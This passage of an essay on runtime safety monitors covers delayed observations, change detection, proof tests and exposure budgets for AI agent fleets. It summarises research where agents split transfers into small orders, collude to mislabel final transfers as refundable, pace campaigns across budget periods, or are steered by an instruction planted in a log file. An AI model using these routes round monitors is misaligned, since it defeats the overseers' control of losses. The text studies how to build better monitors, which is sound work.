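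To handle prediction errors, the method tightens both requirements near the edge of the safe set. If the errors' effect on the controller stays below the level the designer allowed for, the guarantee still covers the whole safe set. If the effect is greater, the guarantee covers only a larger set, which includes some unsafe states. However, tightening the requirements may make them incompatible with each other. Past some point, the designer can't compensate for a worse prediction by being more cautious, because the brakes are not strong enough to meet the tightened requirements.

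The paper tests this in simulation on a car with a delay of 1.2 seconds, which starts 105 metres behind a slower vehicle. Without prediction, the filter broke both the distance requirement and the braking limit. With an accurate prediction it kept to both, and the car's acceleration was the same as without any delay, only 1.2 seconds later. When the filter's delay estimate was set to 0.6 seconds, the plain predictor broke the distance requirement, but the version with tightened requirements kept to both limits. Tightened requirements can therefore compensate for a delay estimate that is wrong by half, at least for one simulated manoeuvre with a well-understood vehicle.

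### Eleven days behind an epidemic

Delay does more damage when the quantity grows in proportion to its own size. In the tank, each additional second of delay adds at most 1.5 units. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the number of cases doubled every three days. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2020) estimated this doubling time from European data and found that the effect of a new restriction typically appeared in the figures only nine days after it began. In the UK, daily confirmed cases rose about eightfold in the nine days after the first control measure. In the meantime, governments could not tell whether a measure was working, and many introduced stronger and stronger ones.

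If a quantity doubles every 3 days and the monitor's readings arrive 10 days late, the quantity has grown by a factor of 2 to the power 10/3, or about ten, by the time each reading arrives. A safe limit of 1,000 would then require a trigger below 100, before allowing any time for the fallback to work. If the true delay is 13 days instead of 10, the factor doubles to about twenty.

A simple trigger can still work under these conditions if it is low enough. Casella (2020), in *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled on the basis of daily test reports?*, modelled a government that imposes a lockdown once reported active cases reach a threshold, which is the same kind of switch as in Simplex. In his model, active cases peaked at 8 times the threshold for the Italian outbreak and 10 times for the French one, partly because of the reporting delay and partly because patients take weeks to recover.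 Suppose a country has 4,000 intensive-care beds and 4% of active cases need one. It can cope with 100,000 active cases, so if cases peak at 8 times the threshold, it must lock down at 12,500. Casella concludes that such a policy can succeed if it is strict and starts early. He is much more pessimistic about using adjustable measures to steer an outbreak along a planned path, because delay, unstable growth and uncertainty together prevent it from working.

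In *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays*, Molnár, Singletary and colleagues (2020) attempted this kind of steering with a barrier function and a predictor. Their basic model divides the population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. The control input is the strictness of public measures, from 0 for none to 1 for total isolation of the infected. They fitted the model to confirmed US cases between March and August 2020 and found that the figures lagged the true state by 11 days. In mid-March, infections grew from a few thousand to over a hundred thousand in that time.

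The controller had to keep the number of infected people below 200,000. Each day, it took the latest data, which described the situation 11 days earlier, used the model to calculate the present state, and chose the mildest measures that satisfied the barrier condition for that state. In a simulation that started on 1 June, infections stayed below the limit while the measures were gradually relaxed until none remained. In reality, the US had a second wave that summer. A larger model with a delay of 9 days gave a similar result for two limits at once, 40,000 people in hospital and 400,000 deaths.

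These simulations assumed that the delay and all other parameters were exactly right, so the predicted state matched the true one almost perfectly. This explains part of the contrast with Casella, who treats uncertainty as one of the main obstacles. Molnár and colleagues do prove what remains of the guarantee when the prediction is off. An error in the prediction makes the measures too strict or too lax by some amount. If that amount never exceeds δ on the scale from 0 to 1, infections still stay below a limit, but a higher one:

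*guaranteed limit = intended limit + (δ/α) × the most new infections per day that total isolation would prevent*

In the simulation α was 0.02 per day, and the fitted model has each infected person infecting at most 0.33 others a day. With these values, measures that are off by one percentage point raise the guaranteed limit on infections from 200,000 to about 240,000, and measures that are off by three points raise it to nearly 400,000. Infections may not climb that high, but the theorem no longer rules it out.

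### What an agent's monitor has to work with

Prediction works in these cases because the designer knows the delay or a bound on it, has a model of how the quantity grows, and has a fallback that acts on that quantity. Closing the gate reduces the flow into the tank, and isolating people reduces the infections that cause further infections.

Some AI agents work under similar conditions. In *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, a single agent runs 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse and has to allow for delivery times when ordering goods. A monitor could keep the warehouse from overflowing the same way it does the tank, by adding the stock on order to the stock on hand and refusing further orders when the sum gets too high. Four of the five agents tested did worse than a fixed set of inventory rules, which is some reason to leave this counting to the monitor. But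 the benchmark also covers prices and product choice, so the result does not show that the agents forgot their pending orders.

An agent doing open-ended work still has the equivalent of the flow meter, because the monitor can log every tool call. Some delays are also known, such as the company's fixed dates for deleting backups and sending invoices. But there is no bound on how long other people take to react. The customer who noticed the wrong price on day 41 might have looked on day 5 or not at all.

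There is usually no model of growth either, because the monitor rarely has information about which programs copy a wrong record or how often. Forecasts learned from past cases might supply some of this, but the guarantees above require a limit on the forecast's largest possible error, which its average error does not provide.

The usual fallback, halting the agent, works like the gate when the harm comes only from the agent's own further actions, such as emails or purchases. It does not work when other processes spread the effect. Suppose an agent writes one wrong record, other programs copy it, and the number of copies doubles every 3 days. If the monitor detects the error after 10 days, there are about ten copies. Halting the agent then does not slow the copying, and three days later there are about twenty. The agent's operator could hold the number at about ten by suspending the copying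 programs, if it has the authority to do so.

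## Effects that no observation shows in time

Prediction worked for the long pipe because the flow meter gave different readings for a full pipe and an empty one. Some effects leave no such trace until it is too late. If all of a monitor's readings are the same whether or not the damage has happened, neither a better model nor a larger margin helps.

### Two histories with the same observations

Suppose a system leaves the recoverable set at some moment in one possible history and never leaves it in another, and the monitor receives the same observations in both up to that moment. The monitor's decision can depend only on those observations, so it must be the same in both histories. Switching would interrupt harmless work in the second history, while not switching would let the system leave the recoverable set in the first.

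Choosing at random does not help a monitor that sees the same observations whether or not a loss will follow. If it switches with probability *p* on those observations, it interrupts needlessly with probability *p* and misses a loss with probability 1 − *p*, so the two error rates always add up to 1. This holds however the monitor decides, so more computing power makes no difference.

Even when nobody is hiding anything, the job that overwrote valid price codes looks the same on day 0 as a job that corrects real typos. If one such job in 200 is harmful, the company can either refuse all 200 or let the harmful one through. If each refusal costs 100 euros, refusing them all costs 20,000. That is worth paying if a harmful job costs 100,000 euros, but not if it costs 10,000. Allowing the jobs may therefore be sensible on average, but it no longer guarantees that the company will prevent the harm.

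Bollig states this reasoning precisely in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026). An observer can conclude that a hidden error has occurred only if it occurred in every run of the system that fits the observations so far. Bollig compares four small systems that emit a steady signal and may suffer an error the observer cannot see directly.

| What the observer sees after an error | Can the observer detect it? |
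|---|---|
| The same steady signal for ever | Never |
| A different signal two steps later | Yes, after two steps |
| A gap in the signal at the moment of the error | Yes, at once, by keeping count of the steps |
| A different signal after some number of steps, however large | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

In the last system, every error comes to light eventually, but the delay has no upper limit, so no margin is long enough to cover it. A company that relies on customers to report wrong prices is in this position at best. The system with the gap is more encouraging because the absence of a signal is evidence. For example, a monitor that checks every night for a backup of about the usual size will detect an empty one even if there is no error message.

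Detecting every error within a fixed number of steps may not be enough for runtime assurance. *A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2022) contrasts diagnosability, where an alarm follows every fault within a finite number of steps, with predictability, where the alarm comes before the fault. If the fault is itself the loss point, as with the wrongly priced letters, runtime assurance needs predictability.

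### What the monitor needs to know

Control theorists call a system observable if its measurements over time determine its whole state. Switching requires less, since the monitor only has to determine which side of a boundary the state is on. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (2022) studies this weaker requirement. A system is functionally observable if its measurements determine one chosen function of the state, even if the rest of the state remains unknown.

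Suppose the engineers replace the level gauge and the flow meter with a single large scale that weighs the tank and its long pipe together. The scale shows the total amount of water in the two, but not how much is in each. The total is enough, because the monitor has to switch when the tank and pipe together hold 92.5 units.

For the price database, the function that matters indicates whether the company still has a clean backup that it can restore before the storage system deletes it. The current prices and the backup dates do not determine its value.

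Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out what a monitor needs when some of its measurements may be false. The setting is a mobile phone network in which a learned controller balances the load between cells, and many of the readings originate in phones that the operator does not control. Suppose that up to *q* of the monitor's sources may be false and nobody knows which. Al-Eryani proves a condition for a monitor that switches only once the system has left the trigger set, assuming no measurement noise and no reaction delay. Such a monitor can guarantee safety exactly when the remaining sources would still determine the safety-relevant quantity after the removal of any 2*q* of them. (The condition is necessary only if the controller could actually bring about the hidden danger.)

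The tank example shows why the number of gauges removed must be twice the number that may be faulty. If the tank has two level gauges and one may be faulty, readings of 60 and 97 leave the monitor with two possible levels, one harmless and one at which it is already too late to prevent harm. With three gauges, the monitor can rely on the two that agree. Three are enough because removing any two still leaves one that gives the level.

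Because the monitor needs only one function of the state, a narrower safety requirement can make it more tolerant of false readings. In Al-Eryani's simulated network of six cells, the monitor could tolerate one false source when the load in every cell mattered, two when only one cell mattered, and three when only the total load mattered. Using the total load raised the tolerance in 78% of 32 simulated networks, but never in chain-shaped ones.

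Independent measurements helped more. With two trusted counters inside the network, the monitor could tolerate one false source among the six based on phone reports. With a third, it could tolerate all six being false at once, because the trusted counters were enough to determine the state. The analysis is a single-author preprint that uses a simplified linear model, and Al-Eryani is more confident in the mechanisms than in the particular numbers. For an AI agent, the closest counterpart to a trusted counter might be a bank's own statement of which payments have gone out, which is better evidence than any number of summaries written by the agent.

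Cross-checking agents against one another is a poor substitute. Al-Eryani also tested a monitor that scores each agent by how well its reports match what the monitor expects from the other agents. The score dropped from 1.00 to 0.02 when a single agent was wrong, but when all the agents reasoned correctly from false readings, no score fell below 0.48 and the system left the safe set.

### Acting on every state that fits the data

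When the data do not determine the true state, a *set-valued monitor* tracks every state consistent with the data and switches as soon as any of them lies outside the trigger set. If the true state is among the tracked states, the monitor will not miss a real danger, but it will sometimes switch when the true state is safe.

Suppose the tank's only gauge fails just after reading 50. The level may then be rising at any rate from 0 to 1.5 units a second. After 10 seconds it could be anywhere between 50 and 65. After about 28 seconds the top of that range reaches 92.5, and the monitor has to close the valve even if no liquid has entered the tank.

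In one of Al-Eryani's simulations with false readings, a monitor that acted on a single wrong candidate never switched, and the system left the safe set at step 16. A monitor that switched as soon as its data allowed conflicting explanations switched at step 5. The set-valued monitor switched at step 13, when the system had come no more than 58% of the way to the limit. A monitor using an ordinary best-fit estimate also switched in time, at step 14, but without a guarantee. The set-valued monitor had to run its candidates forward to the present to correct for the age of its data. Otherwise, it switched too late.

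Al-Eryani shows that the set-valued monitor stays safe however poor the measurements are, provided the noise has a known limit. Poor measurements instead reduce availability, the time during which the unverified controller may work. The monitor avoids needless switching only if the spread of the candidate states is no larger than the gap between the region where the controller should be free to work and the edge of the trigger set. For example, if the tank's controller should be free to work up to level 80 and the trigger is at 92.5, the candidates may span at most 12.5 units. If the spread has no limit, the system stays in fallback permanently.

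The set of candidate states for an agent can grow very quickly, because nothing limits it the way maximum inflow limits the tank's. After one bulk edit, the log may fit both a state in which every edit is right and one in which thousands are wrong. Halting would not help in the second state, so if it is the only fallback, a set-valued monitor would have to refuse the edit. Taken literally, the method would forbid nearly everything an office agent does to shared records. It becomes practical when the designer can rule out most of the candidate states beforehand, for example by limiting each job to 50 records.

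### When the evidence is weak

Observations of a harmful history often differ only slightly from those of a harmless one. Suppose an agent grants refunds whose amounts have a standard deviation of 20 euros, and a faulty update raises the average by 2 euros. The increase is too small to notice in any single refund but becomes detectable in the average of several hundred.

Sequential change detection is the branch of statistics that studies how soon a monitor can detect such a change. Its standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. For each new observation, the monitor calculates how many times more likely that observation is after the change than before it, and adds the logarithm of this ratio to a running total. The monitor resets the total to zero whenever it falls below zero, and raises an alarm when it reaches a threshold *b*.

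*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) derives what the threshold costs. Before the change, the total tends to drift down, and the chance that it climbs from zero to *b* before falling back is at most e to the power −*b*. False alarms are therefore more than e to the power *b* observations apart on average. After the change, the total rises on average by a fixed amount per observation, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence and which measures how much information each observation carries about the change. The total then needs roughly *b* divided by that amount to reach the threshold. Putting the two together gives, to first order:

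*average delay ≈ ln(average number of observations between false alarms) / information per observation*

Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can beat this on worst-case average delay when false alarms are rare. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of his work, describes the proof as the first optimality result for that version of the problem. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) recounts Moustakides's 1986 proof that CUSUM attains the optimum.

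For normally distributed observations whose mean shifts by θ standard deviations, the information per observation is θ²/2. Suppose the company accepts one false alarm per 10,000 observations. The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.21, so a shift of 1 standard deviation takes about 9.21/0.5 = 18 observations to detect, and a shift of 0.1 takes about 9.21/0.005 = 1,840. If the harm is proportional to the shift, the smaller shift does ten times as much damage before the alarm, because it does a tenth as much harm per observation over a hundred times as many observations.

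The first-order formula exaggerates this difference. *Numerical Comparison of CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky, 2009) gives numerically calculated delays for the same rate of false alarms. Multiplying each delay by the size of the shift gives the total shift accumulated by the time of the alarm.

| Shift (standard deviations) | First-order delay | Calculated delay | Accumulated shift |
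|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| 0.5 | 74 | 48.6 | 24.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,840 | 605 | 60.5 |
| 0.01 | 184,000 | 5,637 | 56.4 |

By these calculations, a shift of 0.1 does about four times as much damage as a shift of 1 before the monitor catches it. An agent that overpays by 20 euros per refund gives away about 300 euros before the alarm, while one that overpays by 2 euros gives away about 1,200. If the company can recover at most 500 euros, the monitor will usually catch the larger error in time but not the smaller one.

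The pattern does not hold for the smallest shifts. The accumulated total is slightly lower with a shift of 0.01 than with 0.1, but only because the alarm has little to do with the shift. Even when nothing has changed, the monitor raises an alarm after 10,000 observations on average, so an alarm after 5,637 is weak evidence of a fault.

Reducing false alarms lengthens the detection delay much less than looking for smaller effects does. Moustakides and colleagues find that cutting false alarms from one in 100 observations to one in 10,000 lengthens the delay for a shift of 1 from 5.9 to 14.8 observations. At the lower false-alarm rate, the delay for a shift of 0.1 is 605 observations.

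Better data can shorten these delays, but further analysis of the same refunds cannot do so without raising the rate of false alarms. If the monitor compares each refund with the original invoice, the unexplained variation might fall from 20 euros to 2. The 2-euro error would then be a shift of 1 standard deviation, and the monitor would catch it after about 15 refunds and a loss of 30 euros.

The real problem is harder than the table suggests for two reasons. First, the table gives average delays, but a switching margin must cover the worst case, and an unlucky run of observations can make any delay longer without limit. Second, the calculations assume that observations are independent and that their distribution is known both before and after the change. But an agent's mistakes often come in clusters, and its operator seldom knows beforehand what a fault will look like.

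### Monitors that forget by the clock

CUSUM updates its total once per observation, however much time passes in between. Many monitors instead give evidence less weight as time passes, for example by halving its weight every few minutes. The two approaches are equivalent for a sensor that takes readings at a steady rate, but they can behave very differently for an AI agent, which may act every second in one deployment and wait minutes for a person's approval in another.

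Modgil (2026) tested this in *Bistable by Construction* by replaying 20 recorded runs of a coding agent at different artificial speeds. The monitor kept a score of the agent's "frustration", which rose after signs of trouble and faded with a half-life of 150 seconds. It sounded an alarm at every action where the score was at least 0.7. With one second between actions, the score reached this threshold in all 20 runs and then stayed at or above it almost constantly, with a median of 18 alarms per run. With 60 seconds between actions, it reached the threshold in only one run, and with 150 seconds or more it never did, even though the agent's actions were the same at every speed.

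The cause is easy to calculate for a simpler monitor that Modgil tested, which adds 0.15 to its score for every failed action and has the same half-life and threshold. If the agent acts once a second, the score hardly fades between actions, and five failures in a row set off the alarm. If it acts once a minute, the score loses 24% between actions. Even if every action fails, the score levels off at 0.15/0.24, or about 0.62, which is too low to set off the alarm.

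A CUSUM on the same record of errors gave identical alarms at every agent speed. At the settings tested, however, it fired too often, about 26 times per run in runs of 25 to 59 actions. Sounding the alarm only when the frustration score rises above the threshold, and not while it stays there, cut the alarms to three or fewer per run. But in the one run that people had labelled, these alarms did not match the moments when the annotators would have stepped in.

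Modgil measured a median of 1.5 seconds between actions for a small, fast model, a pace at which the frustration monitor would raise alarms constantly. A later correction limits that finding to the setup tested, because a production system with larger models acted more slowly and had sessions too short for the score to build up. An operator therefore has to measure the agent's pace before choosing a half-life. For latent effects, the danger is mostly that signals arrive too slowly for the score to build up. If complaints about wrong prices arrive a day apart and the half-life is a matter of minutes, the score from each complaint decays to almost nothing before the next arrives.

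### Testing for the hidden condition

The indistinguishability argument applies to a fixed set of monitor observations, but a designer can often add a new one by testing for the hidden condition. Industrial plants do this with equipment that stands idle until an emergency. A fuel shutoff valve, for example, may have seized months ago without any sign during normal operation. Operators therefore test the valve by closing it at fixed intervals, which engineers call a *proof test*.

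If failures are rare, a hidden failure occurs on average halfway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval. The share of the time during which the valve would not work is therefore:

*average unavailability ≈ hidden failure rate × test interval / 2*

If a valve seizes once in 50 years on average and operators test it once a year, it is out of action for 0.02 × 1/2 = 1% of the time. With monthly tests, the figure is less than 0.1%. This assumes that the test finds every failure and that the repair is immediate.

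Unavailability is considerably higher if the test is imperfect. Suppose the yearly test finds only 90% of failures, and the plant replaces the valve every 20 years. The failures that the test can find contribute 0.9% unavailability. The other 10% stay hidden until the replacement and contribute 0.002 × 20/2 = 2%, more than twice as much.

The equivalent for an agent that edits records is a restore drill. The company loads its latest backup into an isolated copy of the system, times the restore, and compares the contents with a source that the agent cannot change. Loading the backup is enough to expose empty files, but only the comparison can reveal wrong prices. Timing the restore checks the assumption used to calculate the loss point. If the restore takes five days instead of two, the loss point for the overwritten prices moves from day 28 to day 25.

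A switching guarantee depends on the longest time that a fault can stay hidden, not the average. In the price example, the company has to compare its prices with the signed contracts at least every 28 days, and more often if the comparison takes time. Premise 3 of the argument against switching, that some actions lead out of the recoverable set before any warning, would then no longer hold for this fault.

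The guarantee requires a complete comparison, which may take too long. At 15 minutes per contract, checking all 200,000 prices takes 50,000 hours. Checking a random sample of 300 takes 75 hours, and if 1% of the prices (2,000) are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the agent changed only 20 prices, the chance is about 3%. Sampling gives only a probability of finding a fault, and like CUSUM it works worst for small faults.

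No test can detect certain latent effects. If the database held the only record of what each customer negotiated, the company would have nothing to compare it with and couldn't tell a wrong price from a right one. Other effects lie in places that the company can't inspect. The company can ask the recipient of a misdirected file to delete it, but can't establish that no copy remains. Bollig uses the term opacity for systems in which an observer can never infer that a particular event has occurred. Designers usually want opacity because it protects secrets, but it hides harmful events equally well.

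A test also has to look for a particular fault. The company can schedule a price comparison because somebody thought prices might be wrong, but it has no test for a fault that nobody thought of. Finally, a test can come too late no matter how often the company repeats it. An hourly check of sent messages can detect a misdirected email only after it has been sent.

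## Harm that exists only in the sum of many actions

A monitor that judges each action separately keeps no running total, so it can let through a large loss made up of small ones, such as when an agent grants many small discounts. Keeping a total is simple when every discount costs exactly 50 euros, but much harder when nobody can tell what an action costs until weeks later.

Harm can build up in at least three ways:

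- In *steady accumulation*, many small actions use up an allowance, as the discounts do.
- A *shared trigger* makes many agents act at once, so the total jumps before anyone has had time to react.
- *Gradual harm without a threshold* also grows with each action, but there is no amount at which it begins to count as harm. Someone who asks an assistant about every decision may slowly stop trusting their own judgement, and no particular answer is to blame.

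### Why approving every action does not limit the total

Suppose a monitor refuses every action that could cause a loss greater than *c*. After *n* actions, the total loss can be as large as *n* × *c*, and the rule doesn't limit *n*. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has permission to restart a service. An attacker who plants an instruction in a log file can make the agent restart the service repeatedly, which keeps it down even though the monitor permits each restart.

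Lowering *c* does not help if the agent can split a large action into small ones. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a program that sets aside part of a budget, called a reserve, before an agent takes a risky action. In one test, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, so a budget of 500 did not cover it. A $50 coupon needed no reserve, so an agent could give away $500 in ten coupons without using any of the budget. Chen closed this gap by counting the running total against the budget. The first $50 uses none of the budget and every dollar after that uses 1.50, so the nine further coupons use 9 × 75 = 675, the same as the refund.

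The same method works for any pricing rule that depends only on the total. If the agent pays, for each action, the price of the total after it minus the price of the total before it, the intermediate terms cancel and splitting saves nothing. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proves this on the condition that all the parts count towards the same total. An agent that spreads the coupons over several sessions or customer accounts pays less unless the designer has linked them.

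Tests before deployment have a similar gap. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) considers a developer who wants to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own infrastructure. The developer divides the task into four milestones and lets the agent try each one ten times from a prepared starting point. Suppose the agent fails all 40 times. If every failure erases its progress, the developer can conclude with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the developer can conclude this for only 10 attempts.

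The obvious remedy is to keep totals while the agent works, as Du and colleagues' system does for each task. It blocks any action that would exceed a total the user has stated, such as three emails. It also tracks the number of tool calls, the number of calls that change data or contact outsiders, and the amount of text the model processes, and compares each with the 95th percentile of past harmless runs. On the hardest of four benchmarks, the whole system reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 38.7% to 16.5%.

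These counts are a weaker limit than they seem. When an agent reaches one of the percentile thresholds, the monitor prompts it to reconsider and then raises the threshold by half. After six such interventions, the threshold is more than eleven times its original value. The counts also cover only a single task, so a large loss can still build up across many tasks. They also give a cancelled draft the same weight as a signed contract, although the contract is hard to undo and the cancelled draft is not.

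### An account of losses that cannot be undone

An *exposure budget* is a running total of the loss that could not be undone. A trusted program updates the total before each action and blocks any action that would push it over a cap. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) proposes such a budget for whole fleets of agents and tests it in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents.

Each agent may spend up to $50,000 per purchase and must keep to a rate limit. The median purchase is about $15,000. The company can recover 75% of the money on average, and it tolerates $250,000 of unrecovered loss over 1,000 time steps, or ticks. Most of the time, each agent proposes a purchase about once every 2,000 ticks. Then a supplier's price alert makes buying look sensible to every agent at once, and for 50 ticks they propose purchases 100 times as often. At these rates, the agents would make about 24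 purchases in the calm period and 125 in the burst.

With only the cap and the rate limit in place, every purchase passed the checks, but the fleet exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs. The excess grew with fleet size, because each new agent adds its own allowance while the company's tolerance stays the same.

| Agents | Average loss as a multiple of tolerance, local checks only |
|---|---|
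| 10 | within the tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 48 |

For each purchase, Mohammadi's account charges a high quantile of the *residual loss*, the loss left after the company has recovered all it can. In the simulation, the 95th percentile of that loss is 52% of the purchase price. The account therefore charges $7,800 for a $15,000 purchase, although the company loses only $3,750 on average.

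The account applies the charge before the purchase goes ahead:

1. The trusted program looks up the charge for this type of action. The agent has no say in it.
2. The program adds the charge to the amounts already reserved or spent by the agent, by the workflow it belongs to and by the company as a whole.
3. If any of these three totals would exceed its budget, the program refuses the purchase.
4. Otherwise it reserves the charge in all three accounts in a single step, and only then lets the purchase through.

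If the purchase isn't completed, the program releases the reservation. Without reservations, agents acting at the same time can overspend. Suppose $10,000 is left in the budget and two agents each check the balance before either has paid. Both see enough for a $7,800 charge, but the two charges together exceed the budget.

With a company-wide budget of $250,000, none of the 300 runs exceeded the tolerance, and the average loss was about 0.48 times the tolerance for every fleet size. Each purchase is charged against the budget as if it will turn out badly, so the budget covers 32 purchases of $15,000. These lose 32 × $3,750 = $120,000 on average, or 48% of the tolerance. More than half of the tolerance therefore goes unused, as long as the purchases do not all turn out badly together.

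The account also limited the total when agents split a large transfer into smaller ones. In one test, colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass the local checks. With only those checks, the full amount went through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. With the shared budget, $459,000 went through, however finely the agents divided the transfer.

### What delay does to the account

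Mohammadi tested a circuit breaker, which lets agents work freely until the observed loss reaches the tolerance, then halts the fleet. It is the same kind of switch as in Simplex, but with no margin. Losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance when the breaker could observe them instantly, but at 2.2 times with a lag of 50 ticks, which is hardly better than having no breaker.

Setting the breaker to trip earlier would not have helped. The burst accounts for 125 of about 149 purchases, so it adds roughly twice the tolerance within 50 ticks. A margin that covered a 50-tick lag would therefore have to be larger than the tolerance.

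The exposure budget avoids this lag by deducting exposure in advance, but delay still causes problems for it. A budget has to cover some period and then reset, and resetting does not undo earlier losses, so they can keep accumulating from one period to the next. Mohammadi simulated an attacker who paced a campaign over three such periods, and 72% of it got through. A single budget for the whole campaign, set at 1.5 times the tolerance, either stopped work altogether or made no difference.

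A shared trigger can also increase the loss on each purchase. If all 50 agents order at once and the alert turns out to be false, every supplier faces a wave of cancellations, and the company may recover much less than usual. Mohammadi simulated a burst that lowered the average recovery from 75% to 25%. The account still added up the ordinary charges, so the ledger showed nothing wrong even though losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs. A $15,000 purchase now lost $11,250 on average, against a charge of $7,800. If all 32 purchases that the budget covers fell within such a burst, they would lose about $360,000.

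The company could raise the charges when it noticed the burst, but it would have to notice almost immediately. With a lag of five ticks, 39% of runs still exceeded the tolerance, and with a lag of ten, the detector was no better than having no detector. During the burst the fleet proposes about 2.5 purchases per tick, which would use up an untouched budget in about 13 ticks, and routine purchases have usually used part of the budget already.

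Mislabelling an action does as much damage as labelling it late. When colluding agents got final transfers recorded as refundable, losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi's design therefore determines each action's type from the tool and the request it sends, and counts an unrecognised action at the highest rate that could apply.

### Do real agents act alike?

The danger from a shared trigger depends on agents responding to it in the same way. To test whether they do, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. About 22% of the tool calls had effects outside the agent, such as payments, deletions or messages. In τ-bench, where several trials attempt the same task, the task largely determined which effects occurred. In AgentDojo, agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instructions. On average, 84% of the agents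 that encountered a given instruction produced the same effect outside the agent, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%.

The τ-bench result is unsurprising because agents with the same task should act similarly. The AgentDojo result is stronger evidence of correlated behavior because the agents acted alike despite having different tasks. Neither benchmark includes a fleet working in one market or shows that recovery gets worse when many agents act together. Mohammadi concludes that correlated effects are "the common case", which seems too strong for evidence from benchmark tasks. Still, the records make it unwise to assume that agents act independently.

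Mohammadi acknowledges that the simulation tests the accounting and not a deployed system. It omits refunds, which makes the budget look more restrictive than it would be. It also sets prices from the known distribution of losses instead of learning them, which makes the budget look safer. The ledger can guarantee that the declared charges stay within the budget, as long as nobody can impersonate an agent and the ledgers stay consistent, but whether the real losses also stay within it depends on the charges.

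### Privacy budgets, where the price is exact

*Differential privacy*, a way of publishing statistics about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member, uses a similar account and has a complete theory for it. The publisher adds random noise to each answer. The account records a number, ε, for each answer. Adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.105 when ε = 0.1.

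Privacy loss is a clear case of cumulative harm. One noisy answer reveals almost nothing about a person, but someone who asks the same question hundreds of times can average out the noise. Under *basic composition*, the privacy-loss bounds of the queries add up, so 100 queries with a bound of 0.1 each have a total bound of 10. This is a weak guarantee, since it allows one person's data to change the probability of a given set of answers by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

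Simple addition assumes that every answer reveals as much as it can. In fact the loss from each answer is random, and high and low losses partly cancel. *Advanced composition* uses this to give a lower total, in exchange for a small probability δ, the slack, that the loss is greater. For *k* queries, each with price ε and no slack of its own, the total is:

*kε(e^ε − 1) + ε√(2k ln(1/δ))*

With *k* = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the first term is 1.05 and the second is 4.80. The total is about 5.9 instead of the 10 given by simple addition, and the factor drops from 22,000 to about 350. Simple addition gives the lower total when there are few queries, up to 28 for these values of ε and δ.

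The standard versions of both rules require the publisher to fix the number of queries and the privacy-loss bound for each one beforehand. The publisher cannot do this when an analyst chooses each query after reading the last answer. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *privacy filter* for this situation. It checks the bounds for the queries so far and, except with a small probability, halts the analysis before the total privacy loss can exceed a set limit.

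For basic composition, the filter only has to keep a running sum. For advanced composition, Rogers and colleagues show that applying the formula to the queries so far can give a wrong answer, because the formula holds for a number of queries chosen in advance, and an analyst who watches the results could stop just when the loss happens to be unusually high. They construct a different filter that is valid in this case too. *DDUO* (2021), a tool that tracks privacy loss in running programs, reports that choosing each query's privacy loss along the way leaves the bound unchanged under basic composition and makes it slightly worse under advanced composition.

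A privacy filter and Mohammadi's account both stop before the budget runs out, but the filter's guarantee is much stronger. The publisher chooses the noise, so the bound on each answer's privacy loss is derived mathematically and does not depend on past cases. The bounds also hold when an adversary picks every query to make the losses coincide. By a theorem of differential privacy, nothing anyone does with an answer after its release can increase its privacy loss.

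The harm from an email is still undetermined when the agent sends it, because it depends on who forwards the email and what they do with it. A running total of harm needs a figure for each action when the agent takes it. But when the clean-up job overwrote 2,000 prices, the eventual harm could still have been anything from almost nothing to 2,000 wrong invoices.

Delay alone does not cause this problem. The thousand letters with the wrong price arrive days after the agent posts them, but the company can calculate beforehand what a wrong letter would cost. It can charge that cost to the account when the letters go out, just as the tank's monitor counts the water still in the pipe.

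### Charging for the worst case

A defender of exposure budgets can reply that the risk estimate for each action does not have to be exact, because an upper bound is enough. Chen's *Foundations* proves this. If the monitor allows an action only when its risk estimate fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts that estimate, the estimates for all allowed actions cannot add up to more than the initial budget. If every estimate is at least as high as the action's true risk, the true risks cannot add up to more than the budget either. If there is a 95% probability that all the estimates are high enough, this conclusion holds with 95% probability.

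The proof takes only a few lines because it assumes the hard part. Chen also assumes that the monitor can observe the exposure from each action and update the total before it assesses the next one. This assumption fails when an effect stays hidden for weeks.

Loss estimates that must hold for a whole sequence of actions also have to be much more cautious than estimates for a single action. If the monitor is allowed a 5% chance of error over 100 actions and divides this evenly among them, it can underestimate the loss from each action only once in 2,000 cases. Estimating such a rare outcome takes thousands of past cases in which the final loss is known.

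Charging an action a high quantile of its possible loss can greatly understate its risk. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing 100,000 euros and otherwise loses nothing. The 95th percentile of its loss is zero, so an account like Mohammadi's would let the agent take it any number of times, even though a hundred such actions lose 400,000 euros on average. Mohammadi mentions *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases, as an alternative. Calculated over the worst 5% of cases, it would charge this action 80,000 euros.

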